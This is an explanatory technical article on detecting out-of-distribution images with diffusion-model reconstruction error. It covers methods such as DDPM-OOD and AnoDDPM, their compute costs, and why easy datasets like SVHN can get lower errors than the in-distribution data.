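# Detecting out-of-distribution images by diffusion reconstruction error, and why each dataset needs its own model

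## Background: out-of-distribution detection and denoising diffusion models

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a new input, here an image, comes from the same source as a given dataset. Machine-learning systems need it because a trained network returns an answer for almost any image. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who mistakenly feeds a chest X-ray into a brain tumour detector. The network would probably return a meaningless prediction. An OOD detector should flag the X-ray before it reaches the network.

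Some OOD detectors use a denoising diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from images of one kind. The detector adds noise to the test image, runs the network to remove it, and treats a large difference between the original and the result as a sign that the image is out of distribution. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) proposed this method in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* to address problems with two older approaches, one based on likelihood and the other on autoencoders.

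### The task

In-distribution (ID) data are the images that the detector should accept, and OOD data are images from any other source. Some detectors learn from examples of both, or from class labels attached to the ID images. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used the highest class probability that a classifier outputs, which tends to be lower for OOD images. The detectors covered here learn only from unlabelled ID images, which is called the unsupervised setting. Unlabelled images are easy to collect, and OOD images are hard to anticipate. As Liu and colleagues point out, a classifier trained to separate ID images from one sort of OOD image performs well only when the OOD images are of that sort.

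The builder of the detector has images x₁, …, xₙ drawn from a distribution D, and constructs a function s that gives each test image x an OOD score s(x). A higher score means that x is more likely to come from outside D. The detector flags x if s(x) is at least a threshold λ, and accepts it otherwise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, gives the same rule. With only ID images available, a natural way to set λ is to score some that were held out from training and pick a value that, say, 95% of them stay below. The detector will then wrongly flag about 5% of future ID images. The builder has no OOD images to test on, so the share that the detector will wrongly accept remains unknown.

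What counts as "another source" depends partly on convention. Zhang and colleagues work with classifiers, and they still count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID if dogs are among the classifier's categories. Without labels, it is harder to distinguish ID from OOD. Graham and colleagues count flipped copies of a dataset's own images as OOD, although every object in them belongs to a familiar class.

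### How researchers measure a detector

To test a detector, researchers run it on ID test images and on images from a second dataset, and summarise the scores by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of OOD images caught against the share of ID images wrongly flagged as the threshold λ varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image scores higher than a randomly chosen ID image, as Hendrycks and Gimpel also explain.

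Suppose three ID images have scores 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD images have scores 3, 5 and 6. The OOD image has the higher score in eight of the nine possible OOD–ID pairs (the exception is 3 against 4), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. If the OOD images scored 0.5, 1.5 and 3, they would be higher in only three of the nine pairs, and the AUROC would drop to 0.33. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate OOD images as more normal than ID images. The score still carries information, since changing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC to 0.67, but in the unsupervised setting nobody knows beforehand that the sign needs changing.

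Researchers can compute the AUROC without choosing a threshold, but it doesn't show how a detector performs at any particular one. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that the AUROC is not ideal when one kind of image is far more common than the other. Suppose that one image in 1,000 is OOD, and that at the chosen threshold the detector catches 95% of OOD images and wrongly flags 10% of ID images. Its AUROC may well exceed 0.9, but the detector raises about 100 false alarms for every OOD image it catches.

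### The datasets

The same few datasets recur in these experiments. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, including airplanes, frogs and trucks, according to co-creator Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. TensorFlow lists SVHN (Street View House Numbers) as containing over 600,000 digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, according to UCF's *CelebA* page. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing and is usually paired with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in the same format. In the notation "CIFAR-10 vs SVHN", CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset and SVHN supplies the OOD images.

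OOD detection is harder on some dataset pairs than others. Near-OOD images closely resemble the ID data, and the standard example is CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, which both contain small photographs of single objects. Zhang and colleagues class SVHN as far-OOD because house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in both content and low-level statistics such as texture. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same grouping. Far-OOD images are easy for classifiers to detect but not always for unsupervised detectors, and the older unsupervised detectors failed worst on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN.

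### Likelihood, and how it fails

A generative model learns the distribution of its training images, and many of these models can compute a new image's likelihood, which is the probability density the model assigns to that image. The obvious way to detect OOD images is to train a generative model on the ID data and flag images with low likelihood. This approach dates back to the 1990s and seemed reliable for a long time.

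Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether likelihood can identify out-of-distribution images. They used Glow, a model whose likelihoods can be computed exactly, and trained it on CIFAR-10. They expressed the likelihoods in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode one colour value of one pixel, so lower numbers mean more likely images. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits, while images from SVHN, a dataset not used in training, averaged 2.389. Glow therefore gave the SVHN images higher likelihoods on average. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods was shifted towards higher values, so the difference was not due to a few unusual images.

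Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST and CelebA vs SVHN, and in two other types of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders. The reversal does not occur in both directions, since a Glow model trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood. For a simplified version of Glow, they traced the effect to the means and variances of the two datasets' pixels together with the curvature of the model's density. A model can therefore give high likelihood to images that are merely simple or low in contrast.

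Glow's likelihood is much worse than guessing as a detector. Graham and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.061 for it on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. Diffusion models also do badly when used this way. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) trained one on CIFAR-10, scored images by a standard bound on the likelihood, and obtained an AUROC of 0.091 on the same pair.

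One of several repairs, the typicality test, flags an image if its likelihood is unusually low or unusually high for ID data. In Graham and colleagues' experiments, it raised CIFAR-10 vs SVHN to 0.886 but lowered CIFAR-10 vs CelebA from 0.523 to 0.403. Density-of-States Estimation, which uses several statistics of the generative model together, did better on both pairs, with 0.964 and 0.546, though the CelebA result is still close to chance.

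### Autoencoders, and the size of the bottleneck

The second approach measures how well a model can reproduce an image. An autoencoder is a network with an encoder, which compresses the image into a short list of numbers (the bottleneck), and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. Training on ID images makes the rebuilt image as close as possible to the original. Because the bottleneck cannot hold everything, the network has to rely on regularities of the ID data, and it should reconstruct images without those regularities less accurately. The OOD score is the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared error (MSE) between the input and output pixels.

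Detection depends on the size of the bottleneck. If it is too small, the network reconstructs even ID images badly. If it is too large, the network can learn to copy its input, and it then reconstructs OOD images as well as ID ones. Graham and colleagues varied the size for several reconstruction methods and found no single setting that worked well on all pairs of datasets. For example, they tested an autoencoder that rebuilds images from a bank of stored patterns. Adding a layer and using a much larger bank raised its score on Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST from 0.569 with the recommended settings to 0.915, but lowered its score on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 from 0.986 to 0.893. Such tuning requires OOD examples, which are not available in the unsupervised setting.

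Even with a well-sized bottleneck, autoencoders have a second problem, similar to the failure of likelihood. Simple images are easy to compress whatever they show. In the same experiments, a plain autoencoder trained on SVHN separated CIFAR-10 almost perfectly (0.994), because object photographs have richer textures than house numbers. One trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.032 against SVHN but 0.753 against CelebA, so changing the sign of its score would have fixed the detection of SVHN but made the detection of CelebA worse than chance.

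### Diffusion models

Graham and colleagues used diffusion models because the amount of noise added to an image can act as the bottleneck, and a user can change that amount after training. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) developed the standard form of these models in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* to generate images. Their method has a fixed part that adds noise and a learned part that removes it.

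The fixed part takes a clean image x₀, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε of the same size, in which every value is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The timestep t runs from 1 to 1,000 and indexes the noise level. As t grows, the number ᾱₜ ("alpha bar") falls from almost 1 to almost 0 on a schedule fixed before training. With the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the formula at t = 100 multiplies the image by about 0.95 and the noise by about 0.32, so the picture is grainy but easy to recognise. At t = 500 the factors are about 0.28 and 0.96. At t = 1,000 the image's factor is about 0.006, so almost none of the image remains.

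The learned part is a single network that serves all noise levels. Each training step draws a clean image, a random timestep and a fresh sample of noise, forms xₜ by the formula above, and gives the network xₜ and t. The network outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error

‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

averaged over images, timesteps and noise samples. No labels enter at any point, which is why the method suits a setting where only unlabelled ID images are available. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

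An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean image, since solving the noising formula for x₀ gives

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

The squared error of x̂₀ is the squared error of ε̂ multiplied by (1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ, which depends only on the noise level. So at any given noise level, the best predictor of the noise is also the best predictor of the image. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) therefore treat the two training targets as alternatives in *DUO*. "Denoiser" below means the trained network used to estimate the clean image.

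Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image. The denoiser that minimizes the expected squared error returns the average of these clean images, weighted by how probable each one is given the noisy image. This average is called the posterior mean. For example, suppose a pixel is equally likely to be −1 or 1 given the noisy image. Guessing 1 gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages to 2. Guessing 0 always gives a squared error of 1, so it is the better guess even though the pixel is never 0. Milanfar and Delbracio (2024) prove the general result in *Denoising* by expanding the expected squared error and setting its derivative with respect to the estimate to zero. They add that such averages look blurred when the noise is strong.

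The average is a weighted one. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) writes out the weights for a closely related noising formula, and in the notation used here a clean image x counts in proportion to how common it is in the training distribution, times

exp(−‖xₜ − √ᾱₜ · x‖² / 2(1 − ᾱₜ))

Images that are closer to the noisy one, once scaled by √ᾱₜ, get more weight in the average, and the noise level determines how much more. For example, if two equally common images have squared distances ‖xₜ − √ᾱₜ · x‖² that differ by 4, the nearer one gets nearly 500 million times the weight of the other when 1 − ᾱₜ is 0.1, but about nine times the weight when 1 − ᾱₜ is 0.9. The average includes only images of the training kind, even when the noisy image was made from another kind.

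*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) explains that when the training set is finite, as all real ones are, the training loss has a single exact minimum, which is a denoiser that averages over only the training images. At low noise, this denoiser would replace a new ID image with its nearest neighbour in the training set, so the reconstruction error would be substantial for both ID and OOD images. Detection by reconstruction therefore depends on networks that stop short of this minimum and learn something about the ID data that generalises beyond the training images.

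## How an image is noised, reconstructed and scored

DDPM-OOD, Graham and colleagues' detector, measures how well a denoiser trained on ID images restores a test image from many different noise levels. Only the first of its six steps involves training.

1. Train a diffusion model on the ID images, without labels. Graham and colleagues used 1,000 timesteps and trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the dataset.
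2. Add noise to the test image at many levels. They used 100 starting timesteps, t = 10, 20, …, 1,000, which give 100 noisy versions of the image.
3. Denoise each version. The network estimates the noise, a procedure called the sampler removes part of it, and the slightly cleaner image goes back into the network. The cycle repeats until no noise is left, and the result is the reconstruction from level t.
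4. Measure the distance between each reconstruction and the original image. Graham and colleagues used the MSE together with LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from the features of a pretrained network, so they had 200 distances per image.
5. Standardise each distance by computing zₜ = (eₜ − μₜ) / σₜ. Here eₜ is the test image's distance at level t, and μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the same distance at the same level over held-out ID images.
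6. Average the standardised distances. The average is the OOD score.

The held-out ID images have to go through steps 2 to 4 once before the detector goes into use. This calibration doesn't change the network's weights.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a detector uses three noise levels and only the MSE, and a test image gives the errors in the fourth column.

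| Noise level | Mean error on held-out ID images | Standard deviation | Test image's error | Standardised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 100 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 3.0 |
| t = 300 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 3.0 |
| t = 600 | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.140 | 0.5 |

The OOD score is (3.0 + 3.0 + 0.5) / 3, or about 2.17. If 95% of the held-out ID images score below 1.4, the builder can set the threshold λ at 1.4, and the detector flags this image.

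The errors need standardising because every image has much larger errors at high noise than at low noise, so the high-noise errors would dominate a plain average. For example, a second image has errors of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.180, which are ordinary at the two lower noise levels and somewhat high at t = 600. Its standardised errors are 0, 0 and 1.5, so its score is 0.5 and the detector accepts it. Without standardisation, its average error would be 0.068, against 0.061 for the first image, and it would look more suspicious than the first.

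### Setting the threshold

The threshold has to be set from the final scores of held-out images, not from a table of the normal distribution. Each standardised error has a standard deviation of 1 on ID data, but the standard deviation of their average depends on how the errors vary together. In the example, it would be about 0.58 if the three errors varied independently and 1 if they always rose and fell together. The real value is probably somewhere in between, since an image with a lot of fine detail is hard to restore from several noise levels.

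The number of held-out images limits how precisely the builder can control false alarms. Javid and colleagues calibrate on 500 in-distribution images. If a builder sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of that many scores, only 25 scores lie above it, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be between 3% and 7%.

Some detectors calibrate on the training data instead. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, use denoising error to detect unfamiliar actions in reinforcement learning, and set the threshold at a chosen percentile of the training-set errors. This saves data, but if the network has partly memorised its training examples, new ID examples would have larger errors, and more of them than intended would exceed the threshold.

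Graham and colleagues also tried replacing the average in step 6 with two learned models of the ID errors, a one-class support vector machine and a Gaussian mixture. The plain average did better. When separating Fashion-MNIST images from vertically flipped ones, for example, it had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.825 and 0.823 for the learned models. Graham and colleagues suspect that the learned models overfit to noisy errors. Unlike the learned models, the average assumes that OOD images have larger errors than ID images. An image with unusually small errors gets a negative score, and DDPM-OOD accepts it as ID, however unusual it is.

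### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

In a diffusion model, the noise acts as a bottleneck by limiting how much information about the test image reaches the model. At t = 1,000 almost none does, and the model generates a new image resembling the ID images. At t = 10 almost all of it does, and the model only removes a faint grain. At the levels in between, the noisy image determines some features of the reconstruction, and the model fills in the others from what it learned about ID images. Changing an autoencoder's bottleneck means training another network, but one trained diffusion model covers all these levels. The detector can therefore apply 100 different bottlenecks to the same image, and the builder doesn't need to know in advance which will reveal an OOD image.

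A little noise hides an image's fine texture, but large shapes stay visible until the noise is much stronger. Wyatt, Leach and colleagues explain in *AnoDDPM* (2022) that this happens because most of the variation in natural images is at low spatial frequencies, in large and smooth structures, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Reconstructions from low noise levels therefore depend mainly on whether the model can restore the image's texture, and those from higher levels also depend on whether it can restore shapes and layout.

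Graham and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Its reconstructions of new SVHN images resemble the originals up to about t = 500 or 600. Reconstructions of OOD images, such as CIFAR-10 objects and CelebA faces, start to drift from the originals after about t = 100 and have almost nothing in common with them by t = 400. Beyond about t = 700, the noisy image carries so little information that the output looks like a fresh sample from the model, whatever the test image was. Reconstruction quality therefore differs most between ID and OOD images at intermediate noise levels.

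The useful range of noise levels varies between pairs of datasets. When Graham and colleagues kept only the reconstructions from t = 200 and below, the AUROC on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 barely changed, from 0.990 to 0.984. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA it fell from 0.685 to 0.456, which is worse than chance. The range probably also depends on image size. Graham and colleagues suggest that larger images stay recoverable at higher noise levels, so reconstructions from noise levels that are useless at 32×32 pixels may be informative at 128×128.

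DDPM-OOD deals with this by weighting all levels equally. The uninformative levels dilute the score, but apparently not by much, because removing the highest levels never improved the average AUROC over all pairs in Graham and colleagues' tests.

### Using a single noise level

AnoDDPM, which came before DDPM-OOD, reconstructs from only one noise level. Wyatt and colleagues designed it to outline tumours in brain scans, not to judge whole images. They train the model on healthy scans, add noise to a test scan up to t = 250, denoise it, and square the difference from the original at each pixel. Pixels where the squared difference exceeds 0.5 count as tumour.

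The noise must be strong enough to hide the tumour, so that the model replaces it with healthy tissue, but weak enough that the model reconstructs the rest of the brain unchanged. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, t = 250 multiplies the image by about 0.72 and the noise by about 0.69, so the two have almost equal weight. Wyatt and colleagues chose this level by trying many and keeping the one that worked best on their data. At t = 750, the model produced a completely different scan. The best level differed greatly between two large tumours that they examined closely, so the choice was a compromise even within one dataset.

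The best level also depends on the type of noise. Wyatt and colleagues found that Gaussian noise left large tumours visible, so the model rebuilt them. They replaced it with simplex noise, a smooth, cloud-like pattern from computer graphics that also disrupts large structures. *Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (2024) compares the two in AnoDDPM. Simplex noise worked best at t = 50, with an AUROC of 0.708, while Gaussian noise needed t = 250 or more and reached only 0.638.

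Many later detectors of this kind start at a quarter of the maximum timestep. *On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports good results with this setting across datasets, but calls the choice arbitrary and says it significantly affects detection. *RDDPM* (2025), a method for marking anomalous regions, uses the same setting, t = 250 out of 1,000.

No fixed noise level is a safe default for whole images. Graham and colleagues adapted AnoDDPM to this task and replaced its simplex noise with Gaussian noise, because simplex noise made the results worse. Raising t from 250 to 500 increased the AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN from 0.378 to 0.510, but lowered it on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 from 0.904 to 0.748. As with autoencoders, a builder would need examples of the OOD images to choose the right level.

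### Denoising in one step

DDPM-OOD and AnoDDPM both remove the noise gradually, through a chain of evaluations (passes of an image through the network). However, a single estimate of the noise is enough to compute an estimate x̂₀ of the clean image, which one-step denoising uses as the reconstruction.

Le Bellier and Audebert (2024), in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, apply this to satellite images. They fix a noise level, make several copies of the test image with independent noise, run the denoiser once on each, and average the distances from the original. Javid and colleagues define the reconstruction error in the same way but also average over several noise levels. Wang and colleagues use the one-step error because it needs only one evaluation, and they say that drawing several noise levels at random is more robust than using a fixed one.

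A one-step reconstruction approximates the posterior mean, so it gets blurrier as the noise increases, while a chain ends in one particular sharp image. The difference is greatest at full noise, where the chain generates a new sample. Javid and colleagues prove that an ideal one-step denoiser at full noise returns the mean of the ID distribution, whatever the input. For SVHN, that mean would be a blur with no readable digit.

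A chain also produces larger squared errors than a one-step estimate. For the pixel that is equally likely to be −1 or 1, the one-step estimate of 0 has a squared error of 1, while a chain that picks −1 or 1 at random has an average squared error of 2. The same factor of two holds for whole ID images if the denoiser is ideal, because the sampled image then varies around the posterior mean as much as the true image does. Standardisation removes this constant factor because it affects the held-out images equally.

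When the diffusion chain is random, two runs on the same test image can produce different reconstructions and therefore different scores. Le Bellier and Audebert regard this variation as a source of error. DDPM-OOD reduces it by averaging over many reconstructions.

Le Bellier and Audebert also propose a method, ODEED, that adds no random noise. It uses the denoiser to compute a fixed path from the image to a noisy version of it, then follows the path back. If the calculation were exact, this would recover any image, ID or OOD. But a computer follows the path in finite steps, which introduces small errors, and ODEED relies on these errors being larger for OOD images.

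### What it costs to score an image

The chains in DDPM-OOD take a lot of compute. With the original sampler, a reconstruction from timestep t takes t model evaluations, so the 100 starting points take 10 + 20 + … + 1,000 = 50,500 evaluations. Generating a new image takes 1,000, so scoring one test image takes as much compute as generating about 50. To reduce this, Graham and colleagues used PLMS, a faster sampler that covers the 1,000 timesteps in 100 larger steps. The chains then take 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 evaluations.

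They also tested how many starting points the detector needs. The table shows the average loss in AUROC, over their 15 pairs of datasets, from using fewer than the full 100.

| Starting points | Highest timestep | Evaluations per image | Average loss in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 5,050 | none |
| 25 | 1,000 | 1,225 | 0.0058 |
| 13 | 1,000 | 637 | 0.0149 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 343 | 0.031 |
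| 12 | 600 | 342 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 196 | 0.065 |

Using a quarter of the starting points barely reduces detection performance, but performance drops quickly with fewer than 13. Of the two versions with about 340 evaluations, the one limited to lower noise levels (up to t = 600), where the chains are shorter, performs better on average. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, however, it had an AUROC of 0.544, against 0.611 for the version with seven starting points spread over the whole range.

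*EigenScore* (2025) gives further evidence that a few low-to-moderate noise levels can be enough. Much like DDPM-OOD, it standardises a value at each level and sums the results, but the value measures the denoiser's uncertainty instead of its reconstruction error. Its average AUROC over twelve dataset pairs was 0.834 with five levels and 0.808 with ten.

Javid and colleagues timed several detectors on an Nvidia A100 GPU, processing one image at a time. DDPM-OOD took 3.62 seconds per image with 350 evaluations, the same number that Heng and colleagues had listed for it in 2024. The version with seven starting points uses 343 evaluations, so both comparisons probably used that version or a similar one. At the same speed, the full version with 5,050 evaluations would take about 52 seconds per image.

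The number of evaluations is only a rough guide to the running time. DUO, the detector that Javid and colleagues propose, took 0.28 seconds for 197 evaluations, about a seventh of the time per evaluation that DDPM-OOD needed. Most of DUO's evaluations don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel. In DDPM-OOD, each step of a chain needs the result of the one before, but the chains are independent of each other. Graham and colleagues point out that running them in parallel could cut the time to that of the longest chain. With PLMS that is 100 evaluations, or roughly one second at the speed Javid and colleagues measured, if the processor can run all the chains at once without slowing down.

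One-step denoising does not require running a chain of denoising steps in sequence. Ten noise levels with five noise samples each would take 50 evaluations, which are independent and can run in parallel. Graham and colleagues consider their method suitable for medical imaging, where a warning within minutes may be acceptable, but less suitable for self-driving cars, which need an answer in real time.

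## Why the error should be larger for unfamiliar images, and when it is smaller

A denoiser trained on ID images turns noisy images into something like ID images, so its reconstruction of an OOD image should differ from the original. Training on the wrong kind of image does add error. But some kinds of image are easier to denoise than others, whichever model is used, so a set of easy OOD images can have a smaller total error than the ID images.

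### How a denoiser pulls an image towards the ID data

To keep the formulas short, write α for √ᾱₜ and β for √(1 − ᾱₜ), so that the noisy image is xₜ = αx + βε. Let pₜ be the density of noisy ID images at this noise level, and let f be the ideal ID denoiser, which returns the posterior mean. Tweedie's formula connects the two:

f(xₜ) = (xₜ + β² ∇log pₜ(xₜ)) / α

The gradient ∇log pₜ(xₜ) points in the direction in which the density of noisy ID images rises fastest. Papers on diffusion models call this gradient "the score", which is different from the OOD score. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) credits the result to Robbins in 1956 and Miyasawa in 1961.

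Up to a constant factor, pₜ(xₜ) is the average of exp(−‖xₜ − αx‖² / 2β²) over all clean ID images x. Taking the gradient multiplies each term by −(xₜ − αx)/β². Dividing by pₜ(xₜ) then gives the gradient of log pₜ, which is the average of −(xₜ − αx)/β² over the clean images, weighted by their probability given xₜ. The same weighted average of x is f(xₜ), so the gradient of log pₜ equals −(xₜ − αf(xₜ))/β². Solving for f(xₜ) gives the formula.

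Without the gradient term, the output would be xₜ/α = x + (β/α)ε, the original image with all its noise. The gradient term shifts this output towards the ID images. The shift mostly removes noise if x is an ID image, but if x is an OOD image it also moves the output away from the original, which is why Graham and colleagues' house-number model turned faces into something else by t = 400. The reconstruction error includes both this displacement and whatever the denoiser fails to recover even on ID images.

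### Splitting the difference in error into two terms

For one-step denoising at a single noise level, Javid and colleagues separate the two effects exactly. Their proof compares f with g, the ideal denoiser for the OOD images, though a detector has no access to g.

Here, the difficulty of a set of images means the lowest average squared error that any denoiser can reach on it. The ideal ID denoiser reaches this minimum on ID images by definition, so its average error on them equals their difficulty.

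For an OOD image, split the residual into two pieces:

x − f(xₜ) = (x − g(xₜ)) + (g(xₜ) − f(xₜ))

Squaring gives the squares of both pieces plus twice their product. The product averages to zero: for a given noisy image the second piece is fixed, and the first piece averages to zero because g(xₜ) is the mean of the OOD images that could have produced xₜ. The average of ‖x − g(xₜ)‖² is the difficulty of the OOD images. What remains is the average of ‖g(xₜ) − f(xₜ)‖², the mismatch between the two denoisers. Subtracting the ID error gives

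OOD error − ID error = (OOD difficulty − ID difficulty) + mismatch

with all errors averaged over images and noise. By Tweedie's formula, the mismatch is also β⁴/α² times the average squared difference between ∇log pₜ and the corresponding gradient for noisy OOD images. It is never negative, and it is the part that the simple argument for reconstruction error relies on. The difference in difficulty can have either sign. The order reverses when the OOD images are easier than the ID images by more than the mismatch.

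How hard images are to denoise depends mainly on how many ways they can vary. Kadkhodaie and colleagues used 80×80-pixel greyscale images of a single disc that differed in only five quantities: the disc's horizontal and vertical position, its size, and the brightness of disc and background. When the noise is weak, an ideal denoiser for these images has an error of about 5σ², where σ = β/α is the noise level relative to the image. Without denoising, the error would be 6,400σ², or σ² for each pixel. Photographs vary in far more than five ways, so even an ideal denoiser leaves a much larger error on them.

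### An example in one dimension

Suppose an "image" is a single number, and ID images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Take α² = β² = 1/2, so signal and noise have equal weight. The noisy ID images then also have mean 0 and variance 1, so the gradient of log pₜ is −xₜ, and Tweedie's formula gives f(xₜ) = (xₜ − xₜ/2)/α = αxₜ. Substituting xₜ = αx + βε gives a reconstruction of x/2 + ε/2. On average, the denoiser pulls every input halfway towards the ID mean. The squared error, averaged over the noise, is

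s(x) = x²/4 + 1/4

ID images score 0.5 on average, since the mean of x² is 1. An image at x = 3, which is rare in the ID data, scores 2.5, so here the score is higher for the less familiar image, as intended.

If the OOD images instead have mean 0 and variance 0.25, their average error is 0.25/4 + 1/4 = 0.3125, which is lower than the ID images' 0.5. An ideal denoiser for the OOD images would have an error of 0.2, so the difference in difficulty is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the mismatch adds only 0.1125. The AUROC is about 0.30. If each image had 3,072 such values, all independent, the AUROC would be practically 0, because the average over so many values hardly varies from one image to the next.

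The table gives this case and three variations on it, with the same α and β.

| ID data | OOD data | ID error | OOD error | Difference in difficulty | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 | Variance 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.3 | 0.1125 |
| Variance 1 | Variance 0.25, mean 3 | 0.5 | 2.5625 | −0.3 | 2.3625 |
| Variance 0.25 | Variance 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Two values, variances 1 and 0.25 | Two values, variances 0.25 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.9925 | 0 | 0.2925 |

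In the second row, the OOD images are as easy to denoise as in the first, but they lie so far from the ID data that the mismatch has the larger effect. With an OOD variance of 0.25, the OOD images have the larger average error only if the means differ by more than about 0.87. The third row swaps the ID and OOD data of the first, so both terms make detection easier. The same asymmetry appears in practice, where models trained on SVHN recognise CIFAR-10 images as OOD far more reliably than models trained on CIFAR-10 recognise SVHN images. In the last row, the two sets are equally difficult to denoise but vary in different directions, so the whole gap in error comes from the mismatch.

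Javid and colleagues prove the general version for normal distributions with a common mean. The OOD images have a smaller average error than the ID images whenever they vary no more in any direction and less in at least one. If the OOD distribution is a rotated copy of the ID distribution, as in the last row, the average OOD error is never smaller than the average ID error.

They also derive the gap between OOD and ID reconstruction error as the noise approaches its maximum, without assuming normally distributed data. At full noise the ideal denoiser returns the ID mean, so the gap becomes the total pixel variance of the OOD images, minus that of the ID images, plus the squared distance between the two means. A set of low-contrast images with a similar mean therefore has a lower reconstruction error than the ID data. This weakness is similar to that of likelihood, whose failure Nalisnick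 and colleagues also traced to pixel means and variances.

### OOD images that lie between ID images

OOD images can have small errors for a second reason, which Javid and colleagues illustrate with ID data on two parallel sheets. The OOD data lie on the plane midway between the sheets and vary in the same way along it, so only the coordinate perpendicular to the sheets distinguishes them from the ID data. This coordinate is −1 or 1 with equal probability for ID images, and 0 for OOD images.

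Strong noise hides which sheet an image came from, so the denoiser returns a value near 0. The error is then about 1 for ID images and almost 0 for OOD images. When the noise is weak, the denoiser returns a value close to −1 or 1. ID images then have almost no error, while OOD images have an error of about 1 because the denoiser moves them onto one of the sheets. With α = β, the average error is still slightly smaller for OOD images (0.39) than for ID images (0.45). It becomes larger for OOD images once β/α falls below about 0.94, which happens near t = 250 with the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues.

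For real images, the distance between the sheets adds up over all pixels. Two groups of 32×32 colour images that differ by 0.2 in every colour value are about 11 units apart rather than 2, and the order would reverse only above about t = 570. Low and intermediate noise levels are therefore less likely to fail this way, unless the ID data contain groups of images very close together.

Running a full chain of denoising steps would not prevent the reversal. An ideal chain ends on one of the two sheets, so an OOD image always has an error of 1. An ID image has an error of 0 if the chain ends on the right sheet and 4 if it ends on the wrong one. OOD images therefore have the larger error on average only if the chain ends on the wrong sheet for less than a quarter of ID images. In the one-dimensional example, an ideal chain adds 0.5 to the average error of both kinds of image, so the gap between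 them stays the same.

Few natural OOD images lie exactly midway between two ID images, but blurred and low-contrast images do tend to lie nearer the middle of a varied ID set than its own members. Javid and colleagues also simulated ID data in four clusters in 16 dimensions, with the OOD data in a round cloud at their centre. As they let each cluster vary in more directions, the AUROC of the ideal reconstruction error dropped from about 0.61 to 0.30. The denoiser's uncertainty about which cluster a sample came from still helped separate OOD from ID data, and some newer detectors measure that uncertainty instead of the error.

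### Measuring the two terms in trained models

The decomposition assumes ideal denoisers, so it may not describe real networks. Javid and colleagues checked this on the two pairs in their benchmark where the one-step MSE was most strongly reversed, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and CIFAR-100 vs SVHN. They used a network trained on each dataset as a stand-in for that dataset's ideal denoiser. Each network's error on images from its own dataset then estimates the difficulty of that dataset. To estimate the mismatch, they gave both networks in each pair the same noisy SVHN images and measured the squared difference between their outputs.

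SVHN was easier to denoise than CIFAR-10 at the noise levels tested, which is consistent with its plain digits on fairly uniform backgrounds. Using a denoiser trained on CIFAR-10 offset only 18% to 51% of this advantage. That denoiser restores house numbers less well than one trained on them, but still better than it restores CIFAR-10 images.

The sum of the estimated terms was within 1.3% of the observed gap at noise levels up to β/α = 0.34 (about t = 100 in the schedule of Ho and colleagues), and within 8.3% at higher levels. This is good evidence that ease of denoising causes the reversal on these two pairs. Since they were the worst cases, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens on other pairs.

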